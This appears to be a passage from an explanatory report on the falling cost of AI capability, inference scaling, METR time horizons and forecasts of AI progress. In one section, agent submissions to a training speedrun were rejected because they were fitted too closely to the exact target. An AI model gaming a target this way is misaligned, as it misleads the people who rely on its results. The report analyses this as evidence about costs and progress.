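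Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Price of Progress*. They collected the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks models and prices. They then calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each price by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models.

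They then fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time.

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores can barely move. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at the same score. The main analysis left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
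|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32.2× | 1.6× |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. The software result rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs rose. On GPQA, costs fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest.

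The cost of reaching a given score depends on both the number of tokens and the price of each, as an example in Jean-Stanislas Denain's reply to Ord for Epoch AI shows. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached about the same score with 5 million. It used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, which is at the low end of Denain's estimate of 5 to 10 times.

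### From $4,560 to 52 cents

The best-known fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score is on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In December 2024, the o3 preview scored 87.5% at a cost of $4,560 per puzzle, using ARC Prize's revised prices. Gundlach and colleagues use an earlier figure of about $3,000. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for $0.52 per puzzle. The cost per puzzle fell by a factor of almost 8,800 in little more than a year, and the score rose by over ten points.

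The choice of starting point accounts for much of that factor. In its cheaper setting, the o3 preview scored 75.7% for $26, which is only 50 times as much as Gemini's cost. Between that setting and the expensive one, each tenfold increase in compute added only about five points. On a curve that flat, a small improvement in the model saves an enormous amount. If each tenfold increase adds b points, a new model that scores g points higher at every level of spending can reach the old score for

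10^(g/b)

times less. With b at 5, a model that is 10 points better saves a factor of 100, and one that is 20 points better saves a factor of 10,000.

Costs fell fastest for the highest scores on GPQA, probably partly because a record score often comes from spending heavily on a model that is barely capable of it. The next model can then reach the same score for much less money. A yearly rate of decline measured from a record score is therefore a poor guide to future prices for tasks that models already do cheaply.

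### The cost of the best score

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model at each date on the three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. These trends come from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the direction is more reliable than the rate.

The cost of matching an existing record can fall while the cost of setting a new one rises. Suppose the price of inference falls tenfold, but beating last year's record takes 100 times as much inference as setting it did. Compared with the cost of setting last year's record, matching it now costs a tenth as much and beating it costs ten times as much.

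Higher spending also accounts for some of the rise in scores. Among the best-value models on GPQA, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 after Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for cost, so about half of the progress came with higher spending. The adjustment made less difference in mathematics and software, and almost none among the seven record-setting models on GPQA, though with only seven models, each better than the last, the effect of spending can't be separated from that of the date.

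*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test on analogue circuits, gives a more recent example. Scoring about 95% cost about $8 for the full set of 150 answers, while scoring about 88% cost less than $3. The last 3.5 points up to the top score cost another $20. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen sharply, but a correct answer has become only somewhat cheaper. On questions that both older and recent models got fully right, the median cost of a correct answer was $0.052 for models released before 2026 and $0.039 for those released since July. The median fell because cheap models had begun to answer correctly. Within each question, the cost of a correct answer rose, because the length of answers grew faster than the price of tokens fell.

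Failures raise the cost of long agent tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) estimates that an attempt at one of its command-line tasks costs $48 on average. Every model spent between 83% and 99% of its total on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't, which came to $838 in total per solved task. The lowest total per solved task was $19, for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4. These averages imply that Astra solved nearly half of the tasks and hy4 about a fifth, so hy4 could not replace Astra on many of them. An operator who could recognise hopeless attempts early would save most of the money, but they can look much like attempts that are going well on a hard task.

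### Why estimates of the fall differ

The largest estimates of price declines come from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which tracked the price per token of the cheapest model to reach a given score on each of six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50. Using only data from January 2024 onwards raised the median to 200. For example, the cheapest model to match GPT-4 on GPQA cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024.

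Some of these trends cover very little time. One relies on four models released over less than eight months, and extrapolating such a trend to a full year exaggerates any unusual drop. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were also the most recent and might not last. It excluded reasoning models because they use so many more tokens that their price per token would be misleading. It also checked six of the trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found broadly similar declines. In the trend with the largest difference, the full cost fell 200-fold per year, while the price per token fell 400-fold.

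Denain later wrote that this analysis isn't ideal evidence for the cost of a given capability. It left out reasoning models, and he thought it was unusually likely to be skewed by models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, estimated every model's capability from its benchmark scores and measured how the price of a given capability changed. Economists use this approach for computers and other products that improve quickly. A conventional price index follows the same product from month to month. If a much better model goes on sale at the price of an older one, and the older one's price stays the same, such an index records no change even though buyers can get more for their money.

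The data include 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. From January 2025 to July 2026, prices fell about 7% a year by the conventional method and about 40% a year by Zhu's main index, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the fall in Zhu's index came entirely from better models. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when several new models went on sale, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

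| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token of the cheapest model at a given score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Emberson and Roodman, as cited by Zhu | Cost of completing tasks | Since 2023 | About 13× |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7× |

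The estimates differ mainly in which models they count. The first three follow the cheapest or best-value way to get a result, so they describe a buyer who always switches to the best offer. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few such buyers would choose. Gundlach and colleagues' results also shrank when they included all models. This explains only part of the difference, because even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell more slowly than the other studies suggest. The studies also cover different periods, and a price per token would not reflect a fall in tokens per answer.

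Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence that the price stayed the same, because Zhu had to apply token counts from a single set of measurements, made in July or August 2026, to all earlier months. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, so they can't show whether that estimate is right.

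### Why prices fall, and what could slow them

Cheaper hardware explains a modest part of the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in prices among cheaper hardware, technical progress and shrinking profits. For hardware, they used an earlier estimate that costs fall by 30% a year. To separate technical progress from shrinking profits, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can offer these models, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them.

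| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better models and software | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Extra fall when closed models are included | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The paper attributes the third row to competition. That row is only a remainder, though, so it could also reflect unpublished technical advances by the developers of closed models. Both benchmarks give similar estimates of progress in models and software, about threefold a year, but each estimate has a wide margin of error.

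Several changes contribute to that progress. Smaller models can match older, larger ones, partly through distillation, and the chip reads half as much for each token when a model has half as many parameters. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two has the same effect. Newer models may also reach an answer in fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. Better serving software wastes less memory when storing past context, so more users fit in a batch. Some models also save time by reading only part of that stored context.

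Some of these savings have limits. Profit margins can shrink only until prices reach costs. Denain expects that models below some size can't have strong general abilities as agents, however well their developers distil them. If so, prices for such work would eventually depend more on hardware and serving. The price of reaching the lowest GPQA scores is falling 1.7-fold a year, not much faster than hardware improves.

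Benchmarks may also make the price of capability seem to fall faster than it has. A small model that has learned the style of a test, or seen some of its questions, can match a large model's score without being as useful. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale and found signs of such contamination in six. Zhu's main estimate was that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.51 a year. Leaving out the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third, the reduction was 0.17 and could have been due to chance.

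Differences in how fast costs fall compound quickly. Denain imagines the first AI system able to build a perfect copy of the web interface for a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. After two years, the same task would cost $500 if the cost fell tenfold a year, but $18,000 if it fell by 40% a year, as in Zhu's main estimate for tokens.

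## What inference scaling does to forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress take the best result at each date and extend the trend. That trend rises when models improve, but also when testers spend more on each task. Developers may keep finding ways to improve models, but spending per task is limited because few buyers will pay more for an AI system's work than a person would charge for the same work.

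Suppose the length of the tasks that the best systems can do grows eightfold each year, and that higher spending per task accounts for a factor of two. If spending stopped rising, task length would grow only fourfold a year. Over three years, it would grow 64-fold instead of 512-fold. Gundlach and colleagues linked about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond to higher spending, and they warn that benchmarks can give a distorted picture of progress per dollar.

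### Better training or longer output

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the two for Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7. He assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Epoch AI had tested the newer model at several output lengths, and when Ord plotted its scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens, they lay close to a straight line.

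The older model's score fell a little below that line. The vertical gap is the improvement at equal output length, which Ord credits to RL. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer outputs, which he credits to inference scaling.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
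| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest outputs had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's, so each answer cost about 30 times as much. On GPQA, the factor was more than 10.

The 92% figure depends partly on assuming a straight line, which can't be right close to a score of zero. Ord tried S-shaped curves instead, and the gain from RL was still much smaller than the gain from longer output. He also notes that if Sonnet 3.7 had started from a better model than Sonnet 3.5, his method would have credited some unrelated improvements to RL, and the true share from longer output would be even larger.

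A harder problem is that the two gains depend on each other. Without RL, Sonnet 3.5 would probably have improved little from using 30 times as many tokens. So the percentages show how much of the improvement carries a recurring cost, but not how much of it developers could have achieved without RL.

Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had studied the same pair of models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and credited only about half of the gain to longer reasoning. They measured the gain in a different unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pre-training compute to get the same improvement. For each family of models, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, found the compute that would match the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the ordinary model's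 compute. On GPQA, the compute-equivalent gain of o1 at high effort over GPT-4o was about 9. Their central estimate for early reasoning models was about 10, within a range of 1 to 100.

To separate the effects of training and longer reasoning, Ho and Berg used Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning switched off. On a logarithmic scale, its improvement over Sonnet 3.5 was about half as large as with reasoning on. If the total gain is tenfold, training and longer reasoning each contribute a factor of about 3.2.

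But Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5 even with reasoning off, so the half that Ho and Berg credit to training includes some gains from longer output. Ord's comparison at equal length removes this effect, which is a good reason to prefer it. The two figures are also shares of different quantities, one of percentage points and the other of orders of magnitude of training compute. Ho and Berg called their own estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to work with and ignored other improvements in pre-training over the same period.

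Neither estimate is much use for forecasting 2027, because both describe a single step at a single company, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Forecasters now need the split between one generation of reasoning models and the next. Ord points out that outsiders can't measure it, because every public release also contains improvements unrelated to RL. The AISI experiments of 2026 suggest that later gains depended less on longer reasoning, since newer models often needed fewer tokens for the same tasks.

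### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the argument about forecasts concerns one trend, the growth of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

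chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. Paying for more attempts would help only with the remaining tasks.

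The people in METR's timings also start with little knowledge of the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Someone who already knows the code might finish much sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. METR researcher David Rein said in a September 2025 podcast interview (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that a four-month doubling time had predicted the time horizons of models since 2024 much better. He had little confidence in any particular curve, though, because there were so few data points. Doubling every four months is eightfold growth in a year.

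METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it gives agents enough tokens for their results to level off. The headline trend therefore doesn't measure what the work costs. The total bill for a test isn't a good measure of that cost either, because agents can be given far more tokens than they need.

### The hourly cost of an agent

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), estimated that since GPT-2, models had grown 4,000-fold in parameters and the tokens generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. By the 2N rule, that is 400 million times as much computation per task. Cheaper chips and better methods offset part of this, but he couldn't find out how much, so he proposed a measure:

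hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon / length of that horizon.

Hourly cost means the cost per hour of human work. If a model with a two-hour horizon spends $10 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $5, however quickly it finishes.

METR had published a chart of time horizon against cost per task for several agents. Both axes are logarithmic, so every line with a slope of 1 joins points with the same hourly cost. Ord looked for the point where each model's curve just touches the lowest-cost line. At this "sweet spot", 1% more spending buys a 1% longer horizon. Horizons grow faster than spending below that point and more slowly above it. He also marked a saturation point, where extending the horizon by 1% takes 10% more spending, a threshold he acknowledged was arbitrary.

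| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Best rate | $120 |

At $350 an hour, o3 would cost $525 for one attempt at a 90-minute task and would fail half the time. A person would charge $180 for the same task. Even at its lowest hourly cost, o3 cost 100 times as much per hour as Grok 4.

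Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend shows what models can do regardless of cost, and practical use will fall further behind it.

Ord had doubts about the prices, though, because METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1, a particularly expensive model. The real figures could be several times lower. Those newer models also have the highest hourly costs, so much of the pattern depends on them. The chart covered only a handful of models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, as he would need to do to support a claim about a trend.

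### When longer tasks simply take more tokens

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that higher spending on AI agents should count as inference scaling only when it rises as a share of what a human would cost for the same task. This is narrower than the usual meaning. He reasons that larger tasks cost more for AI agents just as they do for people, who charge about eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job without being any less efficient.

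Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and last year's best model did one-hour tasks for $6.

| Model | Longest task it does | Cost of that task | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 1 hour | $6 | 5% |
| New model X | 4 hours | $24 | 5% |
| New model Y | 4 hours | $240 | 50% |

Both new models cost more per task than last year's. Developers could repeat X's improvement many times without making AI more expensive than people. Repeating Y's improvement even once would raise its cost relative to a person's another tenfold, to five times the human price.

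Greenblatt expects a model's horizon to grow in proportion to spending at first, as a person's does, and then to level off. Better models extend the proportional part. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence of which kind of progress happened.

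A follow-up linked in the comments under Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* uses METR's data to compare the cost of AI runs with the cost of paying a person to do the same tasks. It estimates each run's cost from its token count. Successful runs near each frontier model's 50% horizon typically cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Horizons doubled about every three months, both with unlimited spending and with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

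The follow-up gives a plausible reason why Ord's figures were so much higher. The cost axis of METR's chart shows a spending limit for each task, and the limit is the same for every task. A model's 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to all its results, so success on a few very long tasks can raise it. The limit then has to be high enough to pay for those tasks, but Ord's formula divides it by the much shorter horizon. GPT-5 typically completed one- to two-hour tasks for $1.29, while it needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

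The 3% figure is probably too low, because it leaves out failed runs and agents may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. When the follow-up included failed runs, o1 and o3 became noticeably more expensive, but there was still no upward trend. If half of all attempts fail, and failures cost as much as successes, the share doubles to 6%. The prices are also approximate, because the token records don't separate input from output.

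Rein's account supports the lower range. He told AXRP that METR limited runs to about 8 million tokens, which on longer tasks cost at most a tenth of an expert's pay. As a rough check, 8 million input tokens at GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million would cost $80, a twelfth of the $960 for eight hours of work at $120 an hour. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive at some point as models learn to use more compute.

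On a fixed benchmark such as GPQA, by contrast, people need as long to answer the questions today as they did two years ago. Any rise in the cost of running a model on it is therefore also a rise relative to human cost. On the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. By Greenblatt's criterion, then, record scores on these tests came with inference scaling, though from a low starting cost. His argument is more convincing for time horizons than for AI progress in general.

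### The budget at which people become cheaper

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to compare agents with people at every budget. The method suits problems where workers can keep improving a numerical score, such as the running time of a program. One curve shows how much people improve the score for a given amount of money, and another shows how much an agent improves it. The agent is usually ahead at small budgets and behind at large ones. The curves cross at a budget that METR calls the agent's expenditure horizon.

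Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and an agent finds 1% for $500 and then nothing more. A person would find only 0.2% with $500 and would need $2,500 to match the agent, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. Once further spending stops improving an agent's result, its horizon is the amount people would need to spend to achieve the same result.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

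METR estimated the human cost from two sources. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which together saved 9.8%, had taken about 142 hours. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with known times, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. The result was about 16 hours per 1% saved, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. This figure excludes most of the time that contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, and the research papers they drew on.

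Six models then worked alone from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100s. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR reran their solutions, the gains were noise, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

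These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 figure is more than METR spent on any run, so it also depends on an assumption about what Opus would have found with more money. The project's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some of the others because they were fitted too closely to the exact target. One of them, for example, stopped adjusting part of the network once the model had almost reached that target.

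The shape of the curves matters more to forecasters than the dollar figures. Several forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI systems will take over AI research, and a company might hope to make that happen sooner by spending more on inference. But these agents soon improved very little with extra spending. Experiments also took up roughly 70% to 90% of most budgets, so cheaper tokens alone would not have changed the result much. METR's set-up probably wasted some of that money, but METR didn't expect a more efficient one to raise the final improvement.

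The test ran each model once on a single problem and did not include people working with agents. The starting code also contained some improvements by earlier agents, which left fewer easy gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon went from nothing to $3,300 between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, which are both fairly recent. If a later agent keeps up with people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross. METR notes that if this happened across the field's main problems, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

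### From cost shares to dates

A rising share of human cost can be turned into a date. Suppose time horizons grow H times a year, and the cost of a task at the horizon grows C times a year. A person's price for such a task also grows H times, because the task is H times longer. The AI system's share of human cost therefore grows by C/H each year, and starting from a share r it reaches 100% after

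ln(1/r) / ln(C/H) years.

If horizons grow by a factor of 8 each year and AI costs grow by a factor of 12, AI cost as a share of human cost grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. Starting from 10%, AI cost would reach parity with human cost after ln(10) / ln(1.5) = 5.7 years. It would never reach parity if AI costs grew by a factor of 8 or less each year.

| Yearly growth in task cost | Yearly growth in share | Parity from 3% | Parity from 10% | Parity from 30% |
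|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12× | 1.5× | 8.6 years | 5.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 16× | 2× | 5.1 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 24× | 3× | 3.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |

The 5.7 years are a loose constraint. If horizons grew eightfold a year for that long, they would lengthen more than 130,000-fold, from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a person over 130 years of full-time work, at about $32 million each. Something else would surely end the trend before cost did. Cost becomes the limit only if the share starts high or grows quickly. Estimates of the starting share range from 3% in the follow-up to almost three times the human price in Ord's figure for o3.

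Passing parity delays the use of a new ability but doesn't prevent it, because the price of a given result keeps falling. If the first demonstration costs P, buyers will pay at most A, and the price falls by a factor of f each year, then buyers have to wait ln(P/A) / ln(f) years. The table applies this formula to a demonstration that costs $50,000, the figure from Denain's example for Epoch AI. The last column uses Zhu's slower estimate for token prices across the whole market.

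| Price that buyers will pay | Falls 10× a year | Falls 5× a year | Falls about 1.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 year | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |
| $500 | 2 years | 2.9 years | 9 years |
| $50 | 3 years | 4.3 years | 13.5 years |

The wait also grows if each new demonstration costs more relative to human labour than the one before. If that relative cost rises by a factor of 1.5 a year after parity, and prices fall fivefold a year, each year of progress adds about three months to the wait. The best horizon would still grow by a factor of 8 a year, but the longest task that costs no more than a person would grow by a factor of only about 5.3. This is the widening gap that Ord predicted, though it is moderate at these rates.

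The same formula also gives the value of spending more now. If prices fall tenfold a year, someone who pays ten times the usual price today can get results a year before they are available at the usual price, but only if current models can produce them at all.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

In early 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Developers could still increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He thought METR's time horizons might keep rising in the meantime, partly because of higher spending on inference. A test that ignores cost could therefore miss the problem he described.

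*METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forecast from about the same time, also predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to the old rate of doubling every seven months. It cites Ord's argument about inference as one possible reason and the end of cheap RL scaling as another. Even so, two years of doubling every three and a half months would make horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, putting them roughly two years ahead of it. If the fast pace lasted through 2027 instead, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months, which the author thought might be enough to double the speed of AI companies' research.

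Denain, replying for Epoch AI, objects that every model in Ord's cost analysis was among the best available when it came out. This sample shows what new abilities cost at first but not how quickly they become cheap, so it makes the cost burden look more permanent than it is. Redwood goes further in its follow-up, arguing that if horizons have been growing at a low and steady share of human cost, there is still room to spend more, and doing so could only bring dates forward.

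So the disagreement comes down to how much rising spending has already contributed to the trend. Count growth in doublings per year:

growth in horizon = growth at a constant share of human cost + e × growth in that share.

Here e is the number of doublings in horizon that one doubling of the share produces. Greenblatt suggests, as an example for tasks that are easy to check, that 8 times as much compute might double the horizon, which would make e one third. Horizons that grow eightfold a year double three times a year. If the share grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, it doubles about 0.58 times and contributes about 0.2 of those three doublings. When the share stops rising, horizons still grow about sevenfold a year, and their doubling time rises from 4 months to 4.3.

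At that rate of return, the share would have to rise about 23-fold a year to explain half of the growth. Starting at 3%, it would pass 100% in little more than a year. That is hard to reconcile with METR's data, where the share stayed flat over a longer period.

The reserve isn't very large either. Raising spending from 3% of human cost to 100% multiplies compute by 33. With e at one third, this lengthens the horizon about 3.2 times, equal to roughly seven months of progress on the current trend. Higher spending could therefore bring a forecast forward by months on tasks of this kind, but only once. The gain would be larger where returns to compute are better. In AISI's results, newer models gained more from large budgets, so returns may be growing.

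The record up to the autumn of 2026 shows no clear slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its index of many benchmarks rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. These figures don't show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* said was likely to begin in 2026, but Ord's main prediction is about 2027 and later.

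The index doesn't hold spending per task constant, so steady growth is compatible with rising costs. METR's time horizons can't settle the matter for the newest models, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added a notice saying so in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. There are some signs of progress without higher spending. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Opus 5 doubled Opus 4.8's result on a test called Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task, though this is Anthropic's claim about its own product.

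A forecaster can guard against the problem by plotting two trends, one for the best result at any price and one for the best result at, say, a tenth of human cost. If the first rises faster than the second, higher spending accounts for part of the progress. In METR's data the two have grown at nearly the same rate, but the data come mostly from well-specified software tasks that take a person less than a day. Projects that last weeks and have changing goals may need far more exploration for each hour of human work, and nobody has yet measured how their cost grows with length.

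## Who can build and run the most capable systems

The cost of a leading result helps determine who can obtain it. Training a leading model and running it at the budget that gives its best results take different resources. Few companies can run many copies at that budget, and the ability to do so largely determines how much work AI systems can do at once. A person or company can have one of these abilities without the others.

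### What a training cluster can serve

Training takes about 6N FLOP per token and generation about 2N, so hardware that trained a model on D tokens can generate about 3D tokens in the same time, if it runs both equally efficiently. If training the example model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took 100 days, the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens over the next 100 days, or 450 billion a day. That is enough for 450,000 tasks a day at 1 million tokens each, but only 4,500 at 100 million tokens each, the limit AISI set for its simulated cyberattack.

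The model's size cancels out of this calculation, but it affects how many chips the developer needs. If an H100 delivers 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the 100-day run needs about 2,600 H100s. The table uses the same speed per chip for a rented eight-chip server and for a fleet equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. The larger figure is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, calculated from the power capacity of the company's data centres.

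| H100 chips | Tokens a day | Tasks a day at 1 million tokens | Tasks a day at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 billion | 1,400 | 14 |
| 2,600 | 450 billion | 450,000 | 4,500 |
| 1.7 million | 290 trillion | 290 million | 2.9 million |

At $2 per chip-hour, the eight-chip server costs $384 a day, or about $28 for each task of 100 million tokens. The training run costs about $12.5 million. Anyone with the model's parameters and a few hundred dollars can therefore run it for a day with a large token budget per task, but running thousands of these tasks a day takes as many chips as training did.

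The real totals could be lower, because chips often use less of their arithmetic capacity when generating text than when training models. They could also be higher, because software can reuse much of its earlier processing of an agent's history. No company gives its whole fleet of chips to a single model, and a flagship model may activate far more than 100 billion parameters per token. The calculation also assumes that the user has the model's parameters. With a closed model, the developer decides who may run it and how much compute they may use.

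### If progress comes from inference after release

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought in February 2025, Ord considers what would happen if larger training runs stopped adding much and most progress came from using more inference compute on each task after a model's release. Ord's revised version of the argument for the research organisation GovAI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), discusses a plateau at about the level of GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.

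Ord starts with the number of copies of a new model that a developer can run. Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that this could mean millions of copies. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the developer can do only 1% as many tasks on the first day. Ord notes that this is equivalent to running the same number of copies 100 times more slowly.

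High inference costs could delay the economic impact of the first human-level systems. If such systems cost much less than people from the start, their owners could use the profits to rent more chips, run more copies and earn even more. But each tenfold increase in inference compute per task can raise the cost of using a system by up to tenfold, so the first human-level systems might cost more than the workers they match. Governments could then see the systems demonstrated, and safety researchers could study them, before they changed the economy.

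Little of this has happened in software. According to the follow-up to Redwood Research's work, successful runs near each model's time horizon cost about 3% of a person's pay. The argument fits open mathematical problems better, since Epoch AI spent about $44,000 for each Erdős conjecture that GPT-6 Astra solved.

Heavy inference also makes stolen parameters less valuable, because the thief still has to pay to run the model. At 1 million tokens per task, the example cluster does 450,000 tasks a day for about $125,000, so stealing the model saves the equivalent of 100 days' running costs. At 100 million tokens per task, the same workload costs $12.5 million a day, so the theft saves only one day's running costs. These figures leave out the cost of the research behind the final training run, which a real thief would also avoid. Open-weight models that need heavy inference would likewise be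 less attractive to users than equally capable models that need little, and would do less to spread dangerous abilities.

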